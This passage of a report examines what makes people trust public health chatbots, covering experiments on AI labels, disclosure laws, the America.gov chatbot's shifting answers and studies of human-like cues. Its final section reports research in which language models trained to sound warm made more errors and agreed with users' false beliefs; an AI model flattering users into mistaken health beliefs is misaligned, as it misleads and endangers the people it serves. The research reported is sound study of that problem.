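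Greussing and colleagues calculate that perceived objectivity accounts for most of the gap in trustworthiness and all of the gap in credibility. But perceived objectivity may not be a separate cause. Ratings of objectivity and trustworthiness rose and fell together so closely that participants may have been expressing one general impression twice. The comparison also put the chatbot at a disadvantage, because a named professor has a title and a reputation to lose, while nobody had heard of ChatAI.

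An earlier experiment by the same team, with 508 people in October 2023, tested whether a warning would lower trust in ChatAI. About half the participants read a disclaimer that the sources of its training data were unknown and that quality might suffer. The disclaimer had no significant effect on trustworthiness or credibility. Participants' existing attitude to chatbots mattered far more. Over half of the participants failed a check of whether they remembered what they had read about the data, but excluding them didn't change the result.

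### Aversion, appreciation and the objective machine

Researchers call it algorithm aversion when people trust a machine's advice less than would be rational, and algorithm appreciation when they trust it too much. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) traces the terms to work from 2015 and 2019. Greussing and colleagues based their prediction on the machine heuristic, the belief that machines are objective because they have no feelings or interests of their own.

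The machine heuristic fits these results worst. The German participants found the professor more objective, and the Americans who watched Robin rated the chatbot lower on integrity. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) expected people to see less political bias in advice about egg freezing from AI than from a nurse, but found no difference.

The term "algorithm aversion" fits better, with two reservations. Some researchers use it for what happens after people see an algorithm make a mistake, and nobody in these experiments saw such a mistake. The penalty also need not be irrational. A person who cannot judge an answer about reflux may reasonably use its source as evidence. If she thinks doctors are right more often than chatbots, she should trust the doctor's answer more, even when the wording is identical. Reis and colleagues call their result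 an anti-AI bias, but showing bias would also require knowing how reliable people thought doctors and chatbots were, and how reliable they actually were at the time.

People can trust a machine's advice more than an amateur's, even when they know it comes from a machine. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a charitable donation in a live chat with either GPT-5.5 or another participant, and were truthfully told which. They rated the LLM as much more trustworthy, by 0.92 standard deviations, though the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they then gave to charity. The LLM also wrote about eight times as many words and gave reasons far more often, so the study does not test whether people trust the same advice less when it is labelled as coming from a machine.

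*AI aversion or appreciation?*, a meta-analysis that pools the results of 163 studies, found that people prefer AI, by 0.27 standard deviations on average, when they think it more capable than a human and see no need for advice tailored to the individual. If either condition fails, they prefer the human by 0.50. Health advice usually fails both, because the alternative is a professional and patients feel that their case is unique. Fixed questions about fever and exposure need less tailoring, but in Robin's case people still thought the software less able than trained staff. In an epidemic, people might therefore prefer chatbots for simple factual questions and humans when they have an unusual condition or job.

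### Is the penalty shrinking?

Across consumer products and services as a whole, people probably do trust advice less when it comes from a machine. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pooled 440 results from about 76,000 people over two decades and found an average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. The aversion was smaller in more realistic studies and has come close to zero in the most recent years. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, pooled 287 results and also found a small and decreasing reluctance to accept AI.

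Experiments on health advice have shown no such decline so far. In July 2025, Landrum and colleagues gave 1,502 US adults advice from a licensed nurse, from an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or from ChatGPT. The nurse's advice scored 3.53 out of 5 for credibility, the AI nurse's 3.13 and ChatGPT's 3.21. Describing the AI nurse as medically trained made no significant difference, which casts some doubt on the idea that better credentials would have helped the chatbot Robin.

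| Experiment | Date | Human adviser | What people rated | Approximate gap in favour of the human (standard deviations) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dennis and colleagues | April 2020 | Trained hotline agent | Ability | 0.4 |
| Greussing and colleagues | February 2024 | Professor | Trustworthiness | 0.5 |
| Reis and colleagues | Published July 2024 | Doctor | Reliability of the advice | 0.3 |
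| Landrum and colleagues | July 2025 | Nurse | Competence | 0.6 |

The four experiments in the table differ in their advisers, countries and questions, and nobody has repeated the same experiment year after year. The table therefore provides weak evidence that the penalty has stayed the same and none that it has grown.

The gap also tends to be larger when people rate the adviser than when they rate the advice. In Landrum and colleagues' experiment, it was about 0.6 standard deviations for the adviser's competence, roughly 0.3 for the credibility of the advice and roughly 0.2 for whether the patient should take it. The gap narrowed similarly in the German and CDC hotline experiments, but not in Reis and colleagues'. It may be smaller for the advice because people can see for themselves that the advice is sensible.

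Landrum and colleagues found that the penalty was no larger for advice about chest pain than for advice about eating eggs, just as it was no larger for severe COVID-19 symptoms than for mild ones in the hotline experiment. So there is no sign yet that higher stakes make people warier of machines in particular. Landrum and colleagues also found that whether the advice matched common sense mattered more when the stakes were high. People doubted correct but surprising advice, such as treating chest discomfort as acid reflux when a heart attack was unlikely, regardless of the source. Public health advice can be surprising in this way, for example when it tells sick people to stay away from a hospital.

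Landrum and colleagues also found that people sceptical of doctors rated the AI nurse as somewhat more competent than other people did. The correlation was weak (0.18) and did not hold for ChatGPT. If the correlation is real, a chatbot might reach some people who would ignore a clinician.

People also respond to the text itself, not just its label. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gave 142 people health information written by professionals or an LLM, sometimes with the labels swapped. People trusted text more when it was labelled as human-written, but they also trusted it more when an LLM had actually written it. An LLM's writing may therefore make up for some of the trust lost when it is labelled as AI. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), 285 people instead preferred an expert's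 writing style to an AI's, with or without labels, and correct labels made little difference.

### Telling users is now a legal duty

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has since 2 August 2026 required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the notice must be clear and come at the start of the first interaction. A public authority that has a chatbot developed and runs it under its own name counts as a provider. So does a company outside the EU if people in the EU use its chatbot's output. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover.

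The duty does not apply if the use of AI is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", in the Act's words as Pinsent Masons quotes them. A health authority would be unwise to count on this exception. The law firm Gleiss Lutz notes that the Commission's guidelines set a particularly strict standard where the audience includes elderly people, minors or people with disabilities, and a public health chatbot serves all these groups.

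Some scripted chatbots fall outside the law. According to the European Commission, the duty covers only AI systems that hold a genuine two-way exchange, as opposed to collecting data or giving automated responses. A decision tree programmed without AI, like Mass General Brigham's, would not be covered. It is less clear whether the duty applies to a chatbot that uses machine learning to choose among stored answers.

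State laws on AI vary across the United States. Fenwick's *The New Regulatory Reality for AI in Healthcare* describes a California law, in force since January 2025, that requires disclosure when health care providers use generative AI. Another California law has applied to companion chatbots since January 2026. Akerman reports that, since the same month, Texas has required licensed practitioners to tell patients in writing about their use of AI. Utah requires mental health chatbots to identify themselves as AI.

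According to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026), eleven states had passed chatbot laws by mid-2026, and most of these laws require operators to disclose that the user is talking to AI. Hawaii's took effect in July 2026, but those in Colorado, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington start in January 2027, and those in Georgia, Idaho and Iowa in July 2027. Many of the laws mainly concern minors and companion chatbots. Six prohibit chatbots from posing as mental health professionals, but none of the broader bills against posing as any licensed clinician had passed by mid-2026.

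### What disclosure costs

The experiments suggest that disclosure will lower users' trust somewhat, but by less than the gaps in the table. Those gaps compare a chatbot with a professional, but an operator who leaves out the notice usually isn't presenting the chatbot as a doctor, and many users will guess that it is a machine. Some people now suspect a machine even when there is none. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, only 64% of those who sought advice from a person believed they had talked to one, although the researchers had promised not to deceive them. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues, 2026), people shown a chat with a human doctor still tended to agree that it was with a machine (5.1 out of 7, compared with 5.9 for a chatbot). If half of a chatbot's users would assume it was a machine anyway,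 a notice changes only the other half's beliefs, and a penalty of 0.3 standard deviations becomes an average loss of about 0.15.

An AI label probably reduces trust at least slightly. Greussing and colleagues cite a 2025 study of vaccination messages in which people rated arguments with an AI label lower than arguments with no label. The effect may be smaller in a chat, because chatbot users have more reason than leaflet readers to suspect AI already. Experiments can also exaggerate the effect by making sure that people notice the label. Landrum and colleagues, for example, removed everyone who could not identify the source of the advice. A real notice that users overlook would reduce trust very little, but it would also inform few people.

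The European Commission hopes that disclosing that an adviser is a machine will help people calibrate their trust, but people can't tell from such a notice which answers to check.

*The transparency dilemma* reports 13 experiments on people who used AI in their work. Those who disclosed this were trusted less, but those exposed by someone else lost even more trust. If the same holds for health authorities, an operator that hides the fact that its advice comes from a chatbot keeps a little more trust at first but risks a larger loss if a journalist finds out during the outbreak.

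## How much depends on who runs the chatbot?

People seem to transfer much of their trust or distrust in an operator to its chatbot. This helps a health authority that people trust. In the United States in 2026, people disagree about whether to trust the health agencies, and the federal government has launched a chatbot that takes its health answers from those agencies.

### How trust carries over

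A person who asks a chatbot how long to isolate usually can't check the answer. She may know nothing about the software, so she judges it by its operator. She probably has an opinion about whether the operator employs competent people, what it wants from her, and whether it will take responsibility for a mistake.

In the hotline experiment described earlier, people who trusted CDC more also thought its supposed chatbot was more capable. But every participant read that CDC ran the hotline, so the experiment did not compare operators. Users were also reportedly suspicious of a hospital chatbot that lacked clear hospital branding, which is weaker evidence that the operator matters.

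A made-up example shows how trust in an operator should affect trust in its chatbot, and vice versa, if people reason well. Suppose a careful operator's chatbot is right 95% of the time and a careless operator's 60%. Dina is 90% sure that her health authority is careful, while Emil is only 40% sure. At first, Dina should expect about 92% of the answers to be right and Emil 74%. Then each of them sees the chatbot make one clear error. Dina's confidence that the authority is careful should drop from 90% to 53%, and Emil's from 40% to 8%. People who trust an operator have reason to trust its chatbot at first, but one visible mistake can greatly reduce their trust in the operator too.

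In principle, eleven right answers in a row would raise Emil's trust from 8% to about 93%, but only if he recognises them as right. If he already believes that vaccines cause autism, he will count each correct answer on that subject as an error, and his trust will fall further. This may be why a distrusted authority finds it so hard to regain trust, with or without a chatbot.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Romanian internet users trusted government websites much more than the news media. *Trust in information sources during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Buturoiu, Corbu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,160 of them in March 2020, when the country had 576 recorded cases. Respondents rated their trust in government websites at 5.36 out of 7, compared with 4.18 for television, newspapers, radio and journalists. These figures are probably favourable to official sources, because more than half of the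 respondents were university graduates and the authorities had had little time to make mistakes.

People who trust the authorities also tend to follow their advice. Buturoiu and colleagues cite research finding that, during the 2009 flu pandemic, Dutch people who trusted their government more were more inclined to get vaccinated and take precautions. In the United States, researchers linked low trust in government to a low vaccination rate. None of this research was about chatbots, and people who trust a government may differ from those who don't in many other ways.

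### An agency's name against AI's

*Working With AI to Persuade* (Karinshak et al., 2023) tested how the stated source of a message in favour of COVID-19 vaccination affects people's response to it. The researchers had GPT-3, an early LLM, write messages, selected good ones, and compared them with messages published by the CDC. Participants judged the GPT-3 messages more effective and their arguments stronger. But when the researchers varied the stated source, participants liked messages less if AI was named as the source, and they preferred public health messages to come from human institutions.

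In the experiment, the quality of the text and the reputation of its source had opposite effects. On this evidence, an agency could have an LLM draft its messages, then check them and publish them under its own name. A chatbot is a harder case because people know both that it belongs to the agency and that a machine writes its answers. In the study by Reis and colleagues, naming a doctor alongside the AI did not restore the trust lost through the AI label. An agency's name may not restore it either, although an agency vouches for a whole service, whereas the doctor was vouching for one answer.

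These participants also saw the CDC's name before the agency changed its position on vaccines and autism. The label could well have a different effect now, and on different people.

### CDC's page on vaccines and autism

Until November 2025, CDC told parents on its website that studies had found no link between vaccines and autism. Koda reports in *What parents should know about autism and vaccines* that the agency then rewrote the page at the direction of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime anti-vaccine activist. The new text stated that studies "have not ruled out the possibility" that infant vaccines contribute to autism. Kennedy's Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes CDC, said the change reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science". Scientists interviewed for Scientific American's *CDC Vaccine Website Promotes Antiscience Claims of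 Autism Ties* called the change anti-science and potentially harmful.

Chatbots could quote accurately from the version of CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* that was online in April 2026 and still give parents quite different answers, depending on the passage. The heading still read "Vaccines do not cause Autism", with an asterisk, but the first key point, above the heading, described that claim as not based on evidence. A footnote explained that the heading remained because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate's health committee. Further down, the agency acknowledged that reviews had found, with a high strength of evidence, no association between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine.

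The page's argument also relies on a standard of proof that no vaccine could meet. Studies can show that any effect must be small, but they can't rule out every possible effect in every group of children. For several other infant vaccines, CDC correctly reported that past reviews had found too little evidence to accept or reject a link. That lack of evidence is a reason to do more research, but not a reason to suspect a link.

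In one passage, the agency used evidence selectively. It cited a large Danish study that found no increased risk of neurodevelopmental disorders from aluminium in vaccines, but highlighted a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome per milligram of aluminium among children born between 2007 and 2018. In 40 such comparisons, about two should look significant by chance. A chatbot that summarised the passage faithfully would repeat this selective emphasis, and a test that checked its answers against its sources would not detect the problem.

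CDC changed the page again in July 2026. The revised version still described the claim that vaccines do not cause autism as not evidence-based (Funk, 2026, *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement*). The next month, President Trump publicly blamed childhood vaccines for a rise in autism and ordered changes to them, although Kennedy's own research had produced no evidence of a link (Seitz and Armour, 2026, *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes*).

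Brown (2026), in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance*, reports that many pediatricians say they can no longer send families to CDC as a trusted source, and that some are writing their own guidance. This is happening during a measles outbreak, and by September the United States had recorded more cases in 2026 than in any year for over three decades, according to CBS News' *Cassidy says Trump needs to be "radically honest" on vaccines*.

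### America.gov

Trump launched America.gov, a chatbot for questions about the federal government, on 29 September 2026. It runs on two commercial LLMs, Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, and is advertised as giving "simple answers only from official government sources". Legum (2026) explains in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* that at launch it could answer questions but not carry out government business. The government plans a version for early 2027 that will let people complete forms and applications, such as those for enrolling in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people.

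The promise limits where America.gov's information comes from, but an LLM still composes the answers rather than following a script, and it can leave out an exception or word a rule badly.

On launch day, the America.gov chatbot told users that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election, which Trump disputes, and that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome. Democrats were delighted. Senator Adam Schiff wrote that it was finally "a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration", according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). An answer that embarrasses the operator is unusually good evidence that the operator hasn't tampered with it, so for a few hours the chatbot may have earned some trust from people who didn't trust the government behind it.

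By the next morning the chatbot was refusing some of the same questions. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that when Lotz asked at about 9:15, the chatbot replied that it did not provide political commentary, including election results. A colleague in Arkansas still got the answer, and Lotz was getting it again by the time the article came out later that day. The chatbot also kept contradicting Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever.

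Legum calls the refusals censorship, which may be right, but other causes would produce the same pattern. A former government technology official told Lotz that a question about an election may be close to the limit of what the model treats as too political, so it answers or refuses by chance. Gemini and Grok may also handle such questions differently, and America.gov reuses some answers for up to two hours. Someone may also have edited the hidden instructions. The General Services Administration, a federal agency, did not immediately answer questions about the chatbot's guardrails, so outsiders could not tell which explanation was correct.

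Nobody could check which explanation was true, and that matters more for trust than the explanation itself. Someone who suspects political interference in answers about an election has reason to suspect it in answers about vaccines. Harmless causes would also be a problem in an epidemic. Two neighbours who ask the same question about quarantine need the same answer, and a stored reply could repeat the old isolation rule for two hours after the authority has changed it. The operator can easily prevent such outdated replies by clearing the stored answers whenever a rule changes.

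### Thirty-seven health questions

Within a day of the chatbot's launch, Céline Gounder, an infectious disease specialist and epidemiologist, asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects. It got some right and some wrong, she reports in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (CBS News, 30 September 2026). She points out that its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs, including the CDC.

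Thirty-seven questions are enough to find faults but too few to measure how common they are. Even a chatbot that answered all 37 correctly could have a true error rate of nearly 8%. America.gov's replies to other questions also changed from hour to hour that day, so results from one afternoon might not have held the next.

Whether a chatbot's answer counts as right can also depend on whether it is checked against the agency's page or the medical evidence. Suppose a parent asks whether vaccines cause autism, and the chatbot, following the agency's page, replies that studies haven't ruled it out. It has used official sources as promised, but it has misled the parent. A doctor would mark that answer wrong, while the chatbot's developers might mark it right.

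A chatbot on a government website has not necessarily been tested carefully. RealFood.gov, a federal website on diet, used Grok for its chatbot. IBTimes UK's *RFK Junior Under Fire After MAHA AI Chatbot Suggests Best Food Options* reports that a user asked it about a diet of foods that fit comfortably in the rectum, and it recommended firm bananas. Most people would laugh at that answer, so it is less dangerous than a plausible error about vaccines, but either error would appear under the government's name.

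### The case for keeping to official pages

A chatbot that keeps to official pages is easier to hold to account. Anyone can compare its answer with the page, and if the page is wrong, critics know whom to blame and what to correct. Doctors and journalists noticed the CDC's new text on autism within days because the text was public, whereas a similar change in an LLM's hidden instructions might have gone unnoticed.

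Having chatbots follow the health authority's advice also keeps the message consistent. The CDC's manual on emergencies lists mixed messages among the mistakes to avoid, and some measures work only if most people follow the same rule. Suppose the authority asks infected people to isolate for ten days, and a popular LLM advises five based on the studies. Even if the LLM's advice fit the evidence better, schools and employers would have to deal with people following two different rules, and those who stayed home for ten days would feel foolish.

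The authority also can't be wrong, in the ordinary sense, about some questions. The legal length of quarantine, for example, is whatever the authority has decided, so an LLM that arrives at a different number is mistaken, however good its reasoning.

The weakness of a chatbot that answers from official web pages is that whoever controls the pages controls every answer. In 2025, a single edit directed by one politician changed what CDC told parents about autism. Before chatbots, parents had to visit that page to see the claim. A chatbot would repeat it to anyone who asked, in a friendly sentence or two, probably without the page's asterisk.

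### Kennedy's case for AI, and the reply

On the day America.gov went online, Kennedy told a summit of his movement, Make America Healthy Again (MAHA), that AI would "free us from medical tyranny" by letting people check the advice they get. He said that officials who say "trust the experts" would never dominate Americans again.

Part of his case is practical. *Whopper of the Week* (2026), from the advocacy group Defend Public Health, quotes him as saying that a patient may have a thousand pages of medical records and six minutes with a doctor, who can't read them in that time. An AI can read them that quickly. The group objects that information is only one part of care, which is true but doesn't answer his point about the doctor's limited time.

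The other part concerns officials who claim too much. Kennedy's example was people who take a vaccine to protect a grandmother and might read in an AI's answer that it does not prevent infection or transmission. He is partly right. The COVID-19 vaccines gave incomplete protection against infection, and it faded, so anyone who promised that a vaccinated person could not pass on the virus was wrong, and a source that acknowledged this early would have deserved more trust. But "does not prevent" overstates the vaccines' limits, and it is badly wrong about the measles vaccine, which protects the great majority of people who get it.

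Ezekiel Emanuel, a cancer specialist and bioethicist, thinks Kennedy misunderstands the technology. He told the Associated Press that AI aggregates the medical literature, so people who use it are getting medical expertise. Perrone (2026), in *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts*, adds that the models behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's health chatbots learn from peer-reviewed papers and professional guidelines, with feedback from doctors. If Emanuel is right, people who use an LLM still rely on experts, but no longer have to rely on particular officials, who at present would include Kennedy. An HHS spokesperson replied that Emanuel had described one narrow use, and that Kennedy wants people to use AI to understand their own data and make better decisions with their doctors.

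Emanuel's argument is strong for measles, where decades of research outweigh any single page. It is much weaker for a virus that appeared last month, because an LLM has little literature to aggregate. Much of what it can find will be the authority's own announcements and rumours about them.

A person who turns from the agency to an LLM still depends on an operator. A company chooses the training text, writes the hidden instructions and can change both overnight. Perrone reports that some prominent MAHA supporters made a similar complaint after the summit, accusing the movement's leaders of growing close to the kind of corporate interests they used to attack.

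### Rules and facts

Much of the conflict between the two designs comes from treating all health questions alike.

| Question | What settles it | How an official page can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How long must I isolate? | The authority's decision | It is out of date or leaves out an exception |
| Does the measles vaccine cause autism? | Decades of studies | The agency contradicts the studies or picks among them |
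| Does the new virus spread through the air? | Nothing yet | The agency sounds surer than it can be |

For the first question, a chatbot should give the official rule and its date. For the second, it should follow the evidence and tell the user when the agency disagrees with most medical bodies. A government chatbot is unlikely to contradict its own minister for long. For the third, the official view is useful mainly because people need to act together before anyone knows the answer, and a chatbot can present it as a precaution rather than a fact.

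This division doesn't remove the dilemma, because many real questions mix the two. A parent who asks during an outbreak whether her baby should get the measles vaccine early wants to know both what the authority recommends and whether to believe it. If she distrusts the authority, she may discount a correct recommendation from America.gov but accept the same one from ChatGPT. In conversations with VIRA, users expressed far more distrust of the vaccine and the institutions behind it than of the chatbot. A distrusted agency might do more good by making its current rules easy for every chatbot to find than by releasing a chatbot under its own name.

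## Does a human-like manner make a health chatbot more trusted?

Giving a chatbot a name, a face and a friendly tone strengthens people's sense that someone is there, and probably raises their trust somewhat. Most studies are small, though, and few can show why trust rises. Training an LLM to sound warm can also make it less accurate and more likely to agree with users who are wrong.

### Computers as social actors

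The usual explanation, proposed by Clifford Nass and colleagues in 1994, is that people treat computers as social actors. They had noticed that people applied the manners and prejudices of human conversation to machines, while agreeing that machines have no feelings. In a 1997 experiment, people rated a tutoring computer with a female voice as more informative about love and relationships than one with a male voice. In another, people did more work for a computer that had helped them earlier. On this account, a few human cues, such as using words and taking turns, trigger habits that people learned from dealing with each other. The effect doesn't require people to believe that the machine is a person, so telling them that it is a machine wouldn't necessarily stop it.

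A chatbot's human-like cues can include a name, a drawn face, a greeting, emoticons, or a short delay with blinking dots, as if someone were typing. Researchers propose that these cues create social presence, the user's feeling that someone is on the other side of the conversation, and that this feeling creates trust, which leads people to follow the advice.

People may respond to such cues less than they used to. When researchers repeated some of the early experiments about 30 years later, people no longer responded socially to desktop computers, perhaps because they had learned separate habits for machines. But a chatbot is much more like a conversation partner than a desktop computer is, so people may still respond socially to chatbots.

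### 174 users of a COVID-19 chatbot

In *Is it COVID or a Cold?*, Brendel, Greve and colleagues (2022) tested most of this chain on real users. In the first half of 2021, they surveyed 174 people who had just used SMASS, a commercial scripted chatbot in German. The chatbot had a drawn face. It greeted people, asked about their symptoms, mostly through buttons, and told them whether to get tested or seek medical help.

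Users who felt more social presence also trusted SMASS more (a correlation of 0.49, where 1 is the maximum), and those who trusted it more were more inclined to follow its advice (0.63). If social presence affects the inclination to follow advice only through trust, the correlation between them should be about 0.49 × 0.63, or 0.31. The observed correlation was 0.30, which closely fits this explanation.

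The reverse order fits the correlations equally well. A user might first decide to follow the advice, then trust the chatbot because she has decided to rely on it, and finally remember the conversation as warmer than it was. The correlations would again multiply to 0.31. They would also do so if trust came first and separately caused both the feeling of warmth and the willingness to comply. A survey that measures everything at once can't distinguish between these three explanations.

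Other factors may also have influenced all the answers. Users who heard what they had expected from SMASS were more inclined to comply (a correlation of 0.53) and reported more trust and more presence. People who disliked the chatbot may have left before the survey.

The averages are more informative than the correlations. On a seven-point scale, users rated their sense of human contact, warmth and sociability with SMASS between 3.2 and 3.5, below the midpoint. Yet they rated their overall trust at 4.9 and their intention to follow its advice at 5.2 to 5.5.

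Brendel and colleagues recommend giving COVID-19 chatbots human-like features and suggest that decision-makers consider requiring them. Their survey can't support these proposals, because all participants used the same chatbot with the same features. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot attribute the effects to particular features, and also warn that "tricking" users into compliance conflicts with informed consent.

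### Changing the cues

In *Ready for Take-off?*, Greulich, Pietrantoni and colleagues (2022) tested two versions of a travel vaccination chatbot with 78 German speakers. One version was plain. The other had a name and a human figure, greeted, thanked and praised the user, varied its wording and talked about itself. Assuming the two groups were about equal in size, the human-like version raised social presence by a little over half a standard deviation.

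Participants who felt more presence rated the chatbot higher on ability, benevolence and integrity, but only the ability and integrity ratings predicted how much they trusted it. Similarly, perceived ability mattered most in the hotline experiment by Dennis and colleagues. So a friendly manner may do little to increase trust if it only makes people think the chatbot means well.

A much larger experiment put the same permanent "AI-generated" label on both versions of its video. In *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust*, Huo, Li and Lin (2026) showed 536 Chinese adults an artificial presenter explaining the health risks of poor sleep, in a video that paused at times for the viewer to choose between two buttons. Half the participants, chosen at random, saw a stylised figure who stood still and began with the medical disclaimer. The others saw a realistic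 figure who gestured, greeted them, introduced herself as an AI and addressed them directly. Both versions gave the same advice.

The second package of cues raised social presence by almost one standard deviation, so human-like cues can increase social presence even when people know they are watching an AI. The later links are less certain because participants rated everything else in the same questionnaire after the video.

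| Link | Standardised coefficient | How the study tested it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cue package to social presence | 0.48 | Random assignment |
| Social presence to the presenter's credibility | 0.48 | Measured only |
| The presenter's credibility to trust in the information | 0.51 | Measured only |
| Trust in the information to intention to use it | 0.54 | Measured only |

Huo and colleagues' published coefficients imply that participants who saw the human-like video trusted the information more, by a little under half a standard deviation. The package probably caused this difference, since the researchers assigned the videos at random. They found no significant direct effect of the package on trust in the information, but the direct effect excludes any influence through the other ratings, as it did for the chatbot label in the hotline experiment. Less than half of the overall difference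 came through presence and then credibility, and even that share depends on assuming that the ratings influenced each other in that order.

The experiment cannot show which cue mattered, because the human-like video differed in face, gestures and wording, and also ran 28 seconds longer. Both versions gave correct advice, so the experiment did not test whether viewers would trust wrong advice more from the realistic presenter. Such trust would matter a great deal in an epidemic, because a human-like presenter could still give an outdated isolation rule.

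### Text, voice and robot

In *Trust by Interface*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that people trusted health information most from a text chat, less from a smart speaker and least from a talking robot. This is the reverse of the order expected if more human cues always meant more trust. The researchers connected GPT-4 to a text chat, an Amazon smart speaker and a home-made robot, and had 16 people look up health questions on all three. Each person did three searches per device, on topics such as the symptoms of an eating disorder, and rated their trust in the information after each search.

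Participants trusted the text chat most and the robot least. Only the difference between these two was statistically significant (p = 0.024), and it would not remain significant after the usual correction for three comparisons. The difference between the text chat and the smart speaker was tiny. The robot was crude and couldn't move, so participants might trust a better one more.

In the interviews, participants gave more useful reasons for preferring text. They were used to reading when they looked up health information. With text, they could also go back to an earlier line, compare two statements and work out what to ask next, whereas they forgot parts of a long spoken answer. One said that while listening she could "do like a million other things". Participants suggested that spoken answers should begin with the main points or sound more like a story than a numbered list.

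These are good reasons to offer text in an emergency. People who have to isolate need to reread the rule to remember when isolation starts, how long it lasts and what would extend it, and they may need to forward it to their employer. A telephone voicebot could send the rule as a text message after the call. Voice is still necessary for people who can't read the text easily.

### A friendly persona and a scientific one

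A chatbot's manner might also affect whether people check its answers. In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) tested this with 57 people from the EU and the UK in July 2025. Participants clicked through a prepared conversation about coffee and heart health. A friendly persona used emojis, jokes and everyday language, while a scientific one used statistics and technical terms.

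Each conversation had three answers, one of which contained an error. Every answer linked to two pages with correct information. Participants then answered three true-or-false questions and earned a small bonus for each correct reply.

Two thirds of the participants never clicked a link. The chatbot's persona did not significantly affect how often they agreed with it, how many questions they got right or how much they trusted it. Participants rated the friendly version's competence at 11.5 out of 15 and the scientific version's at 11.4. The friendly version scored slightly lower on benevolence, though the gap could easily be chance. A study of this size would usually miss a difference in trust smaller than about three quarters of a standard deviation, so it could easily have missed an effect like the one in the sleep videos.

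Degachi and colleagues report that people opened the source pages more often with the friendly persona. This result is shaky because four participants opened source pages more than 20 times each, while most opened none. The statistical method assumes that the variance of such counts is about equal to their average, but here it was 16 times the average, which probably made the result look far more certain than it was.

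The pattern also depended on health literacy, a person's ability to find, understand and use health information. People with high health literacy clicked more links with the friendly persona, while people with low health literacy clicked more with the scientific one. Degachi and colleagues suggest that the second group found the technical language hard to follow and clicked links to look for help. Some participants did complain that they couldn't understand the scientific version. But the low-literacy group had only 17 people, split between the two personas, so a few people who clicked a lot of links could also have produced this pattern.

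They propose that a chatbot could use a warm style when it is confident and a colder, more scientific one when it isn't, to prompt people with low health literacy to check its answers. This seems a poor way to express doubt. If the pattern is real, the same change would make people with high health literacy check less. The scientific style would also be harder for people with low health literacy to read. Saying "I'm not sure about this, please check the current rule" would be clearer to everyone.

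### Training a model to be warm

A scripted chatbot's writers can add a kind sentence to a reply without changing its facts. An LLM generates the facts and tone of a reply together, so changing one may change the other.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style, and trained each model on the rewritten replies. According to an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), GPT-4o was told to keep every fact, validate the user's feelings, offer reassurance and write as if to a trusted friend.

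The researchers tested the models before and after training them to be warmer, using questions on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical exams. The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average and 8.6 points higher on the medical questions. The article's abstract mentions rises of 10 to 30 points, well above this average.

Ibrahim and colleagues also added a personal remark to the questions, or a false belief such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. This changed the gap between the warm and original models.

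| What the user added | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study, gives the example of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call it a hoax, but one trained to be warm may reply that it is fascinating how coughing "can sometimes provide relief".

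One possible cause is that warm people often avoid contradicting others in the human conversations in the training text. A friend who is comforting someone is less likely to correct her at the same moment. A model trained to use more comforting language may therefore also agree more often.

This could be especially harmful in an epidemic, when many users are upset and have heard rumours. Agreement may also make advice more persuasive, since SMASS's users were more willing to follow advice that confirmed their expectations. If the same holds for LLMs, a warm model may be most convincing when it repeats a user's mistake. The experiment covered sadness, anger and happiness, but not fear.

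### Is warmth really to blame?

Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models did about as well as before or better, which suggests that the warmth caused the errors. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

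Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the training conversations did much of the damage. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations, once with the original replies and once with warm rewrites. On medical exam questions, the original replies did as much harm as the warm ones:

| Model | Correct before training | After training on original replies | After training on warm replies |
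| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 57% | 56% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66% | 63% | 62% |
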